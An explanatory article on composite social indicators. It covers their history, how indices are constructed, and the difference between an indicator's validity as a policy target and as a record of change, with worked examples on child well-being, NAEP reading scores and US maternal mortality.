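# Composite social indicators as policy targets and as trackers of change

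## What social indicators are and how they are combined

A social indicator is a statistic, usually repeated over time, that describes a condition of society. Examples include the unemployment rate, the crime rate and life expectancy. The encyclopedia entry *Social Indicators* adds school enrolment, election turnout, average scores on standardised tests and survey answers about life satisfaction. A composite indicator, or index, combines several of these statistics into one number. Governments and foundations publish composites because a reader can't tell from thirty separate series, some rising and some falling, whether things are getting better overall.

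Definitions of "social indicator" differ on which statistics qualify. The New Zealand Ministry of Social Development uses "indicator" only for a statistic whose every change counts as either progress towards a desired outcome or movement away from it. This excludes the average age at which women have their first child, which is an important fact about a society, but a rise in it is not necessarily good or bad for social well-being. A looser definition, which *Social Indicators* traces to the sociologist William F. Ogburn's work on social trends in the 1930s, includes any series that helps describe a society's main features and how they change. In practice, anyone who builds a composite ends up using the stricter definition, because a rise in the total is meant to show improvement, and a series with no better or worse direction cannot contribute to that.

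### Origins

Reformers used social statistics long before the term "social indicator" existed. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* (Cobb and Rixford, 1998) describes campaigners in Philadelphia in the 1810s who compiled tables of prisoners still awaiting trial, apparently to show that the courts had broken down. In 1933 a committee set up by President Herbert Hoover published *Recent Social Trends*, more than 1,500 pages on subjects including population, health and education. Ogburn, who directed the research, wanted the report to present facts and trends without policy advice. Some readers thought it a crowning achievement of social science, but others could find no practical use for it in the middle of the Great Depression.

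The phrase "social indicators" came out of the space programme. In the early 1960s the American Academy of Arts and Sciences carried out a study for the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) of the programme's side effects on American society. The researchers had neither the data to detect such effects nor an agreed framework for analysing them, and some of them worked on that problem instead. Raymond Bauer of Harvard University edited the resulting volume, *Social Indicators* (1966). In *An Evidence-Based Approach to the Construction of Summary Quality-of-Life Indices*, the sociologist Kenneth Land (2004) quotes Bauer's definition of social indicators as statistics and other forms of evidence that show "where we stand and are going with respect to our values and goals".

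Albert Biderman, one of Bauer's contributors, searched two main compilations of American trend statistics for data on 81 national goals that a presidential commission had formulated in 1960. He found data for only 59 percent of them, according to *Social Indicators*, a briefing for the US Congress (Knezo, 1973). All five education goals, all nine economic growth goals and all ten health goals had a matching series, but only three of the thirteen goals for the arts, science and technology did. Goals for the democratic process and for living conditions were also poorly covered.

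Two more publications established the field. Eleanor Sheldon and Wilbert Moore's *Indicators of Social Change* (1968) covered American society in chapters on the family, religion, leisure, health, schooling, social mobility and other areas. *Toward a Social Report* followed in 1969, on the last day of Lyndon Johnson's presidency. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare meant it as a prototype for a social counterpart to the president's annual economic report, and its principal author, the economist Mancur Olson, defined a social indicator as a statistic "of direct normative interest". By then, according to *Social Indicators*, the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan was writing of a social indicators movement. The US Senate twice passed a bill to create a Council of Social Advisors, which would have given the president material for a yearly report on the nation's quality of life.

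Composites played little part in this first wave. Many of the pioneers moved away from summary indices to work on basic research and better data. Funding and political interest then shrank in the 1980s, partly because few people could point to a policy that the indicators had improved. Researchers returned to summary indices in the late 1990s, when they had far more data to combine.

### Building a composite

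The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's research centre, is a standard reference on method. The core steps are to choose the components, adjust them so that higher values mean better outcomes, put them on a common scale, weight them, and combine them. The full sequence also includes steps for filling in missing data and testing how far the results depend on the builder's choices.

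Building a composite indicator starts with defining the concept and choosing the indicators, which may take two thirds of the total time, according to the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*. For their Child Well-Being Index, Land and his colleagues assembled 28 annual series on American children and young people and sorted them into seven areas of life, or domains. They took the domains from more than two decades of research on what people say matters to their satisfaction with life.

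The builder orients the series so that a rise in each one means an improvement. A fall in infant mortality is an improvement, for example, so the builder reverses that series before adding it to one such as household income. The builder also rescales the series, because one may be a percentage and another a rate per 100,000 people. If the builder simply added them, the series with the larger numbers would dominate regardless of its importance.

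A common way to rescale is to set every series to 100 in a chosen base year and record later values as percentage changes from there. Brookings' *Measuring Social Disparities* gives the simplest case: an indicator that rises by 4 percent goes from 100 to 104. In general, let $x_{i,t}$ be the value of indicator $i$ in year $t$, let year 0 be the base year, and let $s_i$ be $+1$ if a rise is an improvement and $-1$ if a fall is. The indexed series is

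$$I_{i,t} = 100\left(1 + s_i\,\frac{x_{i,t}-x_{i,0}}{x_{i,0}}\right)$$

and the composite is the weighted average of the $n$ indexed series,

$$C_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, I_{i,t}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

Each weight $w_i$ is the share of the total that the builder gives to indicator $i$. Every series equals 100 in the base year, so the composite does too.

Suppose, for example, that unemployment falls from 5 to 4 percent, life expectancy rises from 75 to 75.75 years, and crime rises from 400 to 440 offences per 100,000 people. The indexed values are 120, 101 and 90, and with equal weights the composite is 103.7. The formula uses percentage changes, which can be small even when the change is important. Life expectancy therefore barely affects the composite, although nine extra months of life across a whole population is arguably the biggest change of the three.

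The choice of weights is also a judgement. Builders can ask experts, derive weights from correlations in the data, or make them equal. Land makes them equal, citing a result of his with Michael Hagerty that equal weights minimise disagreement among all the weightings that individuals might prefer. The Child Well-Being Index averages its 28 series within seven domains and then averages the domains, so the domains have equal weights but the individual series may not. A series in a domain of two would have a weight of 1/14, and a series in a domain of six would have a weight of 1/42.

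Builders of composite indicators usually combine the components by adding them, as in the formula above. An arithmetic average lets a high score in one component make up for a low score in another, and the European Commission advises builders to decide whether they want that. A geometric average, which multiplies the components together, allows less of this compensation.

Land's figures for 2001 illustrate the whole procedure. The table gives each domain's change from 2000 to 2001 as a percentage of its value in 1975, the base year.

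| Domain | Change, 2000 to 2001 |
|---|---|
| Material well-being | −0.77 |
| Health | −1.68 |
| Safety and behaviour | +4.17 |
| Educational attainment | 0 |
| Place in community | −0.74 |
| Social relationships | +5.56 |
| Emotional and spiritual well-being | +3.57 |

The seven changes average +1.44, which matches the published index's rise from about 102.5 to about 104. The composite rose even though three of its seven domains, including health, got worse that year. Someone who saw only the 104 would know that child well-being, as the index defines it, was about 4 percent above its 1975 level, but not that any domain had declined.

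Some composites use a common scale other than percentages of a base year, and the choice of scale determines which questions a composite can be used to answer. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *An Updated Methodology for the KIDS COUNT Index* (2026) describes a recent change of scale. The foundation has ranked the US states on child well-being since 1990, and now uses 16 indicators in four domains. Under the old method, it converted each state's value on an indicator to a z-score by subtracting that year's average across the states and dividing by that year's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the states were spread). The average z-score is zero every year, so if every state improved by the same amount, no state's score would change. A state could also rise in the ranks when its children were doing no better, because other states did worse.

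The new method fixes the scale to a single year. For each indicator the foundation takes the best and the worst state values of 2019 and scores every later value by its position between them:

$$S = 1000\left(1 - \frac{x - x_{\text{best}}}{x_{\text{worst}} - x_{\text{best}}}\right)$$

If the best state in 2019 had a child poverty rate of 8 percent and the worst had 28 percent (invented figures), a state at 18 percent would score 500. If it later cut its rate to 13 percent, it would score 750, regardless of how other states' rates changed. The foundation caps only the domain and overall scores it publishes, so a state that does better on an indicator than the best state did in 2019 scores above 1,000 on that indicator.

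Switching methods moved no state by more than two places in the rankings, which used data mostly from 2023. The new scores also showed that children in 37 states were faring worse in 2023 than in 2019, with much of the decline coming from education. Rankings cannot show a general decline like this because they only compare states with one another.

### Constructs and validity

Unlike births, which can be counted directly, child well-being is a construct, an attribute that people infer from things they can observe. The term comes from psychology, where *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) used it for a postulated attribute of people that researchers assume a test reflects. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct.

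In their example, scores on a test, X, correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That coefficient is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But a claim that X measures proneness to anxiety has to be tested against other explanations. X might instead measure academic ambition, if ambitious students sweat when told they have failed. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, as a measure of anxiety should. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

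Validity in this sense depends on how a score is interpreted, since the same number can support one interpretation and not another. Knezo gives an example from the American debate over hunger. A paediatrician, R. Mendelsohn, complained that people were treating the expansion of food-stamp plans and the growth of school-lunch budgets as signs that the country was conquering malnutrition. Those figures could be accurate, and valid as measures of government activity, but there was little evidence that they measured hunger. Mendelsohn wanted data on infant deaths, children's height and serious infections, comparing families inside the programmes with families outside.

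Cronbach and Meehl wrote about attributes of people, but their reasoning also applies fairly well to attributes of societies. Arithmetic is enough to check that the Child Well-Being Index stood at about 104 in 2001, but the claim that American children were better off in 2001 than in 1975 is about a construct, so checking it also takes a theory. Research on life satisfaction gives some support to Land's choice of domains, but less to the particular data series within each domain, which were limited to those collected since the 1970s.

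### Two standards

People read social indicators in two ways, and each reading needs its own evidence. The first treats a rise in the figure as progress towards an agreed goal, and the degree to which that holds is the indicator's goal-output validity. The second treats differences in the figure over time as differences in the condition itself, rather than in how it is measured or reported, and the degree to which that holds is its change-indicator validity. The two labels are shorthand for a distinction that Land drew in a 1983 review of the field between policy analysis, where an indicator stands for the result a programme is trying to bring about, and public enlightenment, where a report describes social trends and explains them to citizens. According to *Difficulties of Developing and Using Social Indicators*, the OECD has used indicators for a similar pair of purposes, to describe social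 developments and to judge how effectively society and government alter them. An indicator can meet one standard and fail the other. New Zealand's figure for the average age at first birth could record change accurately without measuring progress towards any goal. Fewer days on which illness keeps people from their normal activities would clearly be an improvement, but rewording the survey question could abruptly shift that figure without any change in people's health.

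## Validity as a measure of goals achieved

A government that announces a fall in infant mortality as an achievement is relying on goal-output validity, because it treats the fall as progress towards an agreed goal. This kind of validity is judged against a particular goal, so an indicator that is valid for one goal may be invalid for another.

### Olson's definition

The standard goes back to Mancur Olson, who defined a social indicator as a statistic "of direct normative interest". According to the rest of his definition, which Land gives in the encyclopedia entry *Social Indicators*, such a statistic helps people reach balanced judgements about the condition of a society. It is always a direct measure of welfare, so if it moves in the right direction while other things remain equal, people are better off. *Social Indicators in Perspective* (Kamrany and Christakis, 1970) quotes another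 of Olson's definitions, in which the statistic measures how far "some social goal or general welfare has been achieved".

Olson wanted such statistics because he thought national income figures "leave out most of the things that make life worth living", such as children's learning and the advance of science, and neglect pollution, crime and illness (quoted in Knezo). Time's *Social Policy*, a news article about *Toward a Social Report*, described the report's aim as measuring the quality of American life, "not how much but how good". In a review also titled *Toward A Social Report*, Karl Taeuber (1970) remarked on the report's brevity and its focus on measurement problems, and concluded that it was best seen as an argument for its own kind of indicators.

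Under Olson's definition, health statistics and crime rates can be social indicators, but the number of doctors or police officers cannot. People want health and safety as ends in themselves, and they want doctors and police as means to those ends. A city may hire more police because crime has gone up. If a country trains more doctors but they cure no more illness than before, it is worse off by the cost of training them. Wilbur Cohen, a senior official at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, complained in 1968 that Americans knew "how many doctors there are, but not how much illness they cure". According to Knezo, this was because agencies produced most of these figures as a by-product of their administrative work, in categories that suited their own regulations.

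The phrase "other things remain equal" is important in this definition. Crime would probably fall if a city imposed a permanent night-time curfew, but few residents would say they were better off. The crime rate would still be a valid measure of the goal of less crime, but it measures welfare as a whole only if the other things people care about, such as being free to go out in the evening, stay roughly the same.

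"Direct" is also a matter of degree. Cobb and Rixford define an indicator more loosely, as a set of statistics that can serve as a "proxy or metaphor" for something else. Most indicators that Olson would accept are proxies to some extent. A crime rate, for example, usually counts offences that police recorded, and some victims never report theirs. The number of police officers is a much more remote proxy for safety, because it can rise while safety falls.

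### What has to hold before a rise means progress

Land lists three requirements for using indicators in this way. Society must agree about what needs improving. It must be possible to decide unambiguously what "getting better" means. And it must be meaningful to aggregate the indicators to the level at which the government defines its policy. Each requirement has met with objections.

The need for agreement on goals worried American researchers most. Knezo reported in 1973 that most students of the subject considered a consensus on goals essential and the basic missing element. She attributed its absence to pluralism and to a democratic system that settles conflicts over values piecemeal. Senator Walter Mondale's bill for a Council of Social Advisors would have made "full social opportunity" a national goal by law, much as he said the country had done with full employment in 1946. The bill's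 sponsors evidently doubted that one phrase was enough, because they later added a Commission on National Goals and Priorities to help the council set priorities.

An indicator needs agreement only on its own goal, so the lack of a general consensus matters less than it might seem. Hardly anyone wants more infant deaths or more violent crime. People disagree much more over how much of one good thing to give up for another, but only a composite requires settling that question, through its weights. Eleanor Sheldon and Land, whose 1972 article Knezo summarises, separated goals that society already acknowledged from goals that were still emerging. Protecting workers from noxious fumes was an acknowledged goal, while making their jobs satisfying in themselves was still emerging. An indicator of exposure to fumes could therefore meet the requirement for agreement when an indicator of job satisfaction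 could not.

People who agree on a goal can also disagree about which direction is better. Nearly everyone favours better health, but Raymond Bauer, in a passage Knezo quotes, wrote that the meaning of health had shifted. Until the mid-1950s the main concern was keeping people alive, so mortality was the relevant measure. Researchers then paid more attention to illness that doesn't kill, which is harder to define than death. Bauer thought the best measure for anyone concerned with what people contribute to society was how far people could carry out their roles as workers, students or parents.

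These measures can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, life expectancy is 70 years, of which people spend 2 in a sickbed or an institution. A new treatment raises life expectancy to 72 years but also raises the time in bed or in care to 5 years. Health has then improved by two years if measured by length of life, but worsened from 68 years to 67 if measured by years free of such illness. More data would not settle which figure measures "better health", because the two reflect different goals. A government can meet Land's requirement only by stating which goal it means.

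The direction of improvement is much clearer for some conditions than for others. Kamrany and Christakis call an indicator "absolute" if experts largely agree on an acceptable level, as with the amount of carbon monoxide in clean air. They call it "relative" if it has no known best value, as with the area of parkland per person or the distance to open space. More parkland is an improvement in a city with hardly any, but at some point it takes up land that people need for housing. Kamrany and Christakis thought that planners could still set bounds on a reasonable rate of change. A relative indicator could then still partly measure goals achieved, since only a rise within the bounds would count as progress.

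The aggregation requirement concerns whose welfare the indicator measures. Kamrany and Christakis warn that aggregates mask specific problems. They give the example of American children, whose learning had improved significantly since the 1950s, although the learning of poor and disadvantaged children had not improved in proportion. Suppose that 80 percent of pupils gain 5 points on a test and the poorest 20 percent lose 5, so the average rises by 3 points. The indicator correctly records a success if the policy was meant to raise average attainment, but it hides a failure if the policy was meant to help the poorest pupils.

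Otis Dudley Duncan thought any aggregation was premature and preferred to improve the separate series first. His objection is strong against a single figure for the nation's welfare, because in the late 1960s nobody had a defensible way of adding health to safety or education. It is weaker against an indicator with one subject and one population, such as the reading scores of poor children. A government that wants to help those children can publish their average score, which is the level of aggregation that Land requires.

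### Separating a programme's effect from everything else

An indicator can meet all three requirements and still not show that a policy worked. A fall in crime is progress towards less crime whatever its cause, but a minister who claims credit for the fall is making a further claim, about causation. Let $I_0$ be the value of an indicator before a programme begins, $I_1$ its value afterwards, and $I_1^{*}$ the value it would have reached by then without the programme. The observed change has two parts:

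$$I_1 - I_0 = (I_1 - I_1^{*}) + (I_1^{*} - I_0)$$

The first bracket is the programme's effect and the second is the effect of everything else. Suppose a city installs better street lighting and burglaries fall from 500 to 450 a year. If they would have fallen to 460 anyway, the lighting prevented 10 burglaries and other causes account for the remaining 40. A programme can also succeed while its indicator gets worse. If burglaries rise from 500 to 520 but would otherwise have reached 560, the lighting prevented 40.

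The city can observe $I_0$ and $I_1$, but it has to estimate $I_1^{*}$. Olson proposed supplementing social indicators with "policy accounts", which would relate the resources that go into a programme to the changes it produces in an indicator. The usual way to estimate $I_1^{*}$ is to compare people or places inside a programme with similar ones outside it, as the paediatrician Mendelsohn wanted to do with food aid. The comparison becomes less reliable as the groups become less similar. For example, families who apply for aid may be hungrier than families who don't, which could make an effective programme look useless.

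A national policy needs a national indicator, but if a programme covers the whole country at once, there is no similar group outside it to compare with. Evidence about effects therefore tends to come from trials and local studies, and someone has to work out what those results imply for the national figure.

Sheldon and Land's criteria for indicators meant to guide policy include causal knowledge. As Knezo paraphrases them, people must agree that the indicator reflects the problem, the data must fit an explanation of what causes the condition, a set of social goals must define the preferred state, and the indicator must come with remedies that could change it. They observed that counting homicides does not make murder less likely, and they judged knowledge of causes to be the weakest part of the field. Similarly, Kamrany and Christakis held that economic indicators had succeeded mainly because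 economists had a theory of national income and tools such as taxation and monetary policy, and that the social sphere had neither.

The economist Nestor Terleckyj's work on national goals accounting was the fullest early attempt to supply the missing accounts. In *Measuring Progress Towards Social Goals* (1970), he selected about 20 indicators of important objectives. Life expectancy at birth and the number of people with chronic disabilities represented health, the rate of violent crime represented public safety, and the number of people in or near poverty represented equity. He had to piece most of the figures together because the statistical system was not designed to provide them. Researchers could specify what to measure for the quality of the physical environment but had no data, and they had not yet worked out what to measure for leisure.

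Terleckyj then moved from measuring conditions to estimating how far they could improve. The results appeared in the National Planning Association's *Improvements in the quality of life* (1975), which covers possibilities in the United States from 1974 to 1983. In its simplest form, an account of this kind needs an estimate $a_{ij}$ of how far one unit of spending on activity $j$ would move indicator $i$. If the government spends $x_j$ on each of $m$ activities, the expected change in the indicator is

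$$\Delta I_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{ij}\,x_j$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each billion dollars spent on job training lifts 100,000 people out of poverty and prevents 1,000 violent crimes, and that each billion spent on youth services lifts 20,000 out of poverty and prevents 4,000 violent crimes. Spending two billion dollars on training and one billion on youth services would then lift 220,000 people out of poverty and prevent 6,000 violent crimes. A government could compare this result with that of any other way of spending three billion dollars.

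The arithmetic is simple, but the coefficients are hard to estimate. With 20 indicators and 20 activities there are 400 coefficients, and each is a causal claim that needs its own evidence. The simple sum also assumes that the effects are additive, whereas training might do more for young people already helped by youth services. Kamrany and Christakis wanted planners to include such interactions when they compared benefits with costs, which would require even more estimates. Sheldon and another colleague, Howard Freeman, thought the whole analogy between social and economic accounts was a fallacy.

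Policy accounting has a better record within a single field. Land describes a computer model that the US National Cancer Institute used to plan for the year 2000. Its researchers simulated how different combinations of prevention, education, screening and treatment would affect cancer deaths. The results led to a decision to fund prevention rather than additional clinical treatment. The institute's task was easier than compiling a national account of welfare because few people dispute that fewer cancer deaths would be better, deaths are fairly easy to count, and medical research had already studied many of the causes. Land expected future applications to come in fields like this, where researchers can define what to include and know the limitations of their data. Elsewhere, Human Resources Development Canada's *The Use of Social Indicators as Evaluation Instruments* (1998) set out options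 for using indicators to measure the impacts of the department's work.

### Changing goals

Sheldon and Freeman also objected to confining the term "social indicator" to statistics of direct normative interest, because normative interests shift and a list of indicators chosen to match a society's current goals will go out of date. For example, a list from the same period by Kamrany and Christakis included the number of "illegitimate children" alongside crimes and school drop-outs. Many people today would not regard a rise in births outside marriage as a loss of welfare in itself.

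The sociologist Abbott Ferriss described a way of working that accepts this. He called measures of policy goals "criterion indicators", and Land sets out his five-step cycle for using them, which had emerged in American policy on health, education and child welfare:

1. Find a criterion indicator whose direction or rate of change ought to be different.
2. Gather evidence from experiments, field research or theory about what would change it.
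3. Launch a decentralised programme to move the indicator by a specific amount by a target date.
4. Check the trend periodically and adjust the strategy.
5. Set new goals as the programme reaches the first ones.

In this model, a goal only has to stay fixed until the target date, which is much easier than agreeing on permanent national goals. The second step also brings in the causal evidence that Sheldon and Land asked for.

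The cycle has a weakness, however, in that the people who revise the goals may be the people whose performance is in question. If officials can replace an indicator halfway through, they can drop one that is going badly and adopt one that is going well. The obvious protection is to fix the indicator and the amount in advance and to go on publishing the old series after the goal has changed, so that outsiders can judge the programme by the goal it started with. (Setting a target also gives people a reason to distort the figure, which is a separate problem.)

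### Outputs that are also inputs

Sheldon and Freeman's other objection was that the output of one process is the input of another. Health is an output of medical care and an input to work, since people who are ill produce less. Public safety is an output of policing and an input to business and schooling. If nearly everything is both, Olson's test no longer seems to work, because it requires a distinction between the results people want and the means of getting them.

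The best reply is that the line between inputs and outputs depends on the goal. A health department that aims to reduce illness can treat illness as its output, even though an economics ministry would treat the same figure as an input to growth. But this reply gives up Olson's apparent assumption that some statistics measure welfare directly in all cases, because it counts a statistic as an output only with respect to a stated goal.

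Some policy analysts responded by widening the class of indicators. Duncan MacRae defined "policy indicators" as measures of the variables that belong in a broadly policy-relevant system of public statistics. Land treats this definition as an extension of Olson's approach and similar in meaning to Ferriss's criterion indicators, but MacRae's wording does not require a direct measure of welfare. Read broadly, it could include the number of doctors in a country that has too few.

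Some inputs are worth tracking because they change before the outcomes do. Land contrasts the share of people who do not smoke, a preventive indicator, with the number of days on which ill health limits people's activities, a criterion indicator. Smoking can take decades to cause cancer, so a government that waited for cancer deaths to fall would learn very late whether its anti-smoking campaign was working. A fall in smoking is earlier evidence of success, and it is good evidence because research has firmly established the link between smoking and disease. The number of police officers has no such reliable link with safety. Input indicators are therefore useful, but a rise in one counts as progress only to the extent that evidence links it to the desired outcome.

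### A hard case: years of schooling

Average years of schooling is hard to classify as an end or a means because many people value education both for its own sake and for what it leads to. If a country raises the average from 12 years to 13, whether that is progress depends on which goal the country had.

If the goal was to give more young people the opportunity to stay in education, the extra year measures success almost directly. The measure is imperfect because a law that raises the leaving age would also increase the average, by compelling pupils to stay who would rather have left.

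If the goal is learning, years of schooling measure an input, as the number of doctors does for health. In 1967 Cohen complained, as quoted by Knezo, that practically none of the available data on American education measured what students had learned, although the country was spending billions of dollars a year on teaching them. If pupils know no more after 13 years than they used to know after 12, the indicator rises by a year even though pupils have spent the extra year in school without learning more. Test scores would be a more direct measure if the tests cover what schools are supposed to teach.

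If the goal was higher earnings, the extra year of schooling is a means, and its effect is easy to overestimate. People with more schooling may earn more, but this doesn't show that everyone would earn more if everyone stayed in school longer. Employers may use schooling to rank applicants. If they used to ask for 12 years and now ask for 13, each applicant needs the additional year just to keep the same rank. Comparing individuals would then make the benefit look large, even though average national earnings would hardly change.

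The double role also causes trouble when a composite includes both schooling and income. Suppose the two have equal weights and a 10 percent rise in schooling causes a 4 percent rise in income. The composite rises by 7 percent, with 5 points coming directly from schooling and 2 from income. That figure is defensible if people value schooling in itself as much as they value income. If they value schooling only for the income it brings, the improvement is 4 percent, and the composite overstates it by counting the means as well as the end. Whoever builds the composite cannot tell from the two series which of these is true, and has to decide what schooling is for before including it.

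## Validity as a record of change

An indicator has change-indicator validity to the extent that its movements reflect real change. Someone who only wants to know whether young people stay in school longer than they used to needs only this kind of validity, and does not have to decide what schooling is for. The validity of a series depends on the comparison, so the same series can be a good record of change from 2018 to 2024 but a bad one from 2000 to 2024.

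### Duncan's requirement

Duncan's *Toward Social Reporting* (1969) set a minimum standard for any claim about social change. Researchers must have measured the same variable at two times, and the measurements must be comparable and reliable enough for people to trust the difference.

Let $x_t$ be the published figure in year $t$ and $\theta_t$ the true value of the condition. The figure also contains a systematic error $b_t$, which pushes the whole year's result in one direction, and a chance error $e_t$. The difference between two years is then

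$$x_1 - x_0 = (\theta_1-\theta_0) + (b_1-b_0) + (e_1-e_0)$$

Measurements from two years are comparable if the systematic error is the same in both. They are reliable enough if chance errors are small compared with the change people want to detect.

A constant systematic error doesn't distort measured change, because it cancels out. Suppose that people exaggerate how often they vote, so a survey puts turnout 8 points too high at every election. If true turnout falls from 60 to 55 percent, the survey shows a fall from 68 to 63, which is still the correct 5-point drop. Similarly, if the police record half of all burglaries every year, their count is far too low but its percentage change is correct.

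Chance error is a problem even when nothing about the measurement has changed. The American maternal mortality rate is the number of women per 100,000 live births who die while pregnant, or within 42 days of the end of a pregnancy, from a cause related to the pregnancy. Tsai's *NCHS Releases Final 2024 Maternal Mortality Data* reports a rate of 17.9 in 2024 (649 deaths) and 18.6 in 2023 (669 deaths), a difference that was not statistically significant. The American Hospital Association headlined its article *CDC finds maternal mortality rate dropped in 2024*, although the text calls the two rates statistically similar. If these deaths occur independently, a yearly count of about 660 has a standard deviation of roughly 26 from chance alone, and the difference between two such counts has one of roughly 36, so a fall of 20 deaths is well within the range expected from chance.

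The scale also has to stay fixed. *A Framework for Investigating Change over Time* sets the same condition for measurement to remain valid over time. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's old z-scores didn't meet this condition because the foundation reset the zero point every year.

### Descriptive indicators and social reporting

Duncan's requirement does not involve goals, so it suits a much wider class of statistics than Olson's direct measures of welfare. The encyclopedia entry *Social Indicators* calls these statistics descriptive indicators, and they match the looser definition of a social indicator that goes back to Ogburn. Some are simple, such as the death rate at a given age. Life expectancy is more abstract because it combines the death rates at every age, and life expectancy free of disability adds data on illness. Comparability can fail in any of the combined series, so each added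 series increases the risk.

The sociologist Heinz-Herbert Noll, in *Social Indicators and Quality of Life Research*, separates monitoring social change from measuring welfare, much as Land did. Measuring welfare requires agreement on how society should change, but monitoring is useful without it. For example, policymakers need to know about shifts in values and ways of life even when no programme aims to alter them. Descriptive indicators still involve value judgements, since someone decides what is worth counting, but people who disagree about whether a trend is welcome can use the same figures.

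The main use of descriptive indicators is in reports to the public, or social reporting. Drawing on Robert Parke and David Seidman (1978), *Social Indicators* gives it four tasks:

1. Describe social trends.
2. Explain why a series behaves as it does, and how that affects its interpretation.
3. Point out important relationships among series.
4. Document the consequences that can reasonably be attributed to a change.

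American household size is a good subject for such a report. It fell between 1960 and 1976, and a report could explain why (more people lived alone, for example) and relate the fall to trends in marriage and births. It could also describe the effect on income. Bianchi (1980), in *Racial differences in per capita income, 1960–76*, calculated that smaller households accounted for 13 percent of the improvement in income per person among both black and white Americans.

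The last three tasks depend on the first. If a trend is an artefact of measurement, there is no social cause to find, but a search may still turn up plausible candidates. Artefacts arise when the instrument changes, when the make-up of the population changes, or when people change how they respond to the measure.

### Changes in the instrument

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track what they know. In 1986 its reading scores fell steeply for some pupils. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that most members of an expert panel blamed changes in the test's design and administration, which they thought might have affected poorer students in particular. One member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, maintained that the declines were real.

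Later analysis did not rule out her view. Education Week (1990) described a report that concluded that reading proficiency fell slightly at every age level between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its earlier level by 1988. The report attributed the 1986 declines mainly to assessors asking the 1984 questions in a different context, but the results were not fully understood, and NAEP officials again declined to publish the 1986 scores. Zwick (1992) also wrote that changes to the test produced only part of the apparent drop, and that NAEP had since become much more cautious about changes that seem minor.

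The report's advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure". But schools change what they teach, and a reading test fixed in 1984 would keep measuring how well pupils do the reading tasks of 1984, which might matter less each decade. The usual compromise is to run the old and new versions side by side for a year. Suppose the average score was 212 on the old test in 1984 and 204 on the new one in 1986. If a random half of the 1986 pupils take the old version and average 210, then 6 points of the 8-point drop come from the change of test and 2 from the pupils. The report similarly recommended that NAEP use individual questions for long-range trends only after including them in two consecutive assessments.

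Improving an instrument can also make its earlier and later results incomparable. According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page by the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), studies before 2003 found that the causes of death written on American death certificates failed to identify as many as half of all maternal deaths. The 2003 revision of the standard certificate therefore added a checkbox for whether the woman had been pregnant in the past year. States adopted it at different times, the last in 2017. NCHS advises against comparing rates from before and after the checkbox, or using its data for trends during the transition.

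The gradual adoption made the artefact hard to see. Suppose the true rate is constant at 16 deaths per 100,000 births, the old certificate catches half of them, and the new one catches all. If states with a share $a_t$ of births use the new certificate in year $t$, the national figure is

$$x_t = 16\left[0.5\,(1-a_t) + a_t\right] = 8\,(1+a_t)$$

As $a_t$ goes from 0 to 1, the measured rate rises from 8 to 16. If every state had switched on the same day, the rate would have doubled at once and people would have suspected the form was the cause. Because the states switched over 15 years, the same doubling looks like a steady decline in the safety of childbirth.

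Sources disagree about how much of the rise was an artefact. In a webinar, the CDC, the federal public health agency that includes NCHS, attributed most of the rise to the changes in data collection. COSSA, an association of social science organisations, went further in *NCHS Releases First Estimate of Maternal Mortality in 13 Years*, reporting that NCHS had found no significant change in the rate since 1999. But *Population-level factors associated with maternal mortality in the United States, 1997–2012*, a statistical analysis of state data, associated only 31.1 percent of the increase with the new certificate and 31.0 percent with obesity.

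The NCHS explanation seems better supported, because the agency examined how the certificates identify deaths. In a regression on state data, part of an artefact can look like an effect of obesity if both rose over the same years. Still, the evidence for a large artefact does not rule out a smaller real increase.

Researchers can sometimes repair a series by applying one rule to all of its records. In *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates*, MacDorman, Thoma and Declercq (2020) used the words certifiers had written on certificates from 2016 and 2017 to recode deaths as maternal if the text mentioned pregnancy and as non-maternal if it did not. Researchers could in principle apply such a rule to earlier certificates without a pregnancy checkbox, although it would miss deaths where the certifier wrote nothing about pregnancy. The trend would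 be sound only if certifiers omitted pregnancy equally often in every period.

The checkbox also introduced new errors, because certifiers sometimes tick it by mistake. More than half of these errors involve women over 45, so NCHS stopped relying on the box alone for anyone aged 45 or older. This improved the figures but changed the instrument again. *Maternal Mortality in the United States* (2020) introduced the new coding method along with the official rate for 2018, the first since 2007.

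### Changes in the population

A national figure is an average over groups, so it can change when conditions within the groups change or when the groups' relative sizes change. Maternal mortality is highest among women aged 40 and over, so if older mothers accounted for a larger share of births, the national rate would rise even if childbirth were no more dangerous at any age. Davis et al. (2017), in *Maternal age and maternal mortality, United States*, set out to separate these two effects.

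Land's 1983 review of the field gives an example from Bianchi's work on household incomes, with black income expressed as a proportion of white income.

| Households | 1970 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| All | .63 | .64 |
| Husband-wife | .70 | .75 |
| Female-headed | .72 | .79 |

The overall ratio hardly moved, although black households gained considerably on white households of the same type. This was because female-headed households, which had lower incomes, became more common, and the increase was greater among black Americans. *Racial Differences in Family Living Arrangements and Economic Well-Being* found that living arrangements changed more among black families, and that racial differences in these arrangements were greater than in 1965.

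An example with invented incomes and household shares shows how this works. In the example, white husband-wife households have an income of 100 in both 1970 and 1976, and white female-headed households have an income of 40. Bianchi's ratios then give black husband-wife households 70 in 1970 and 75 in 1976, and black female-headed households 28.8 in 1970 and 31.6 in 1976. Female-headed households grow in the example from 10 to 12 percent of white households and from 26 to 36 percent of black households.

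| | 1970 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| White average | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| Black average | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| Ratio | .63 | .64 |

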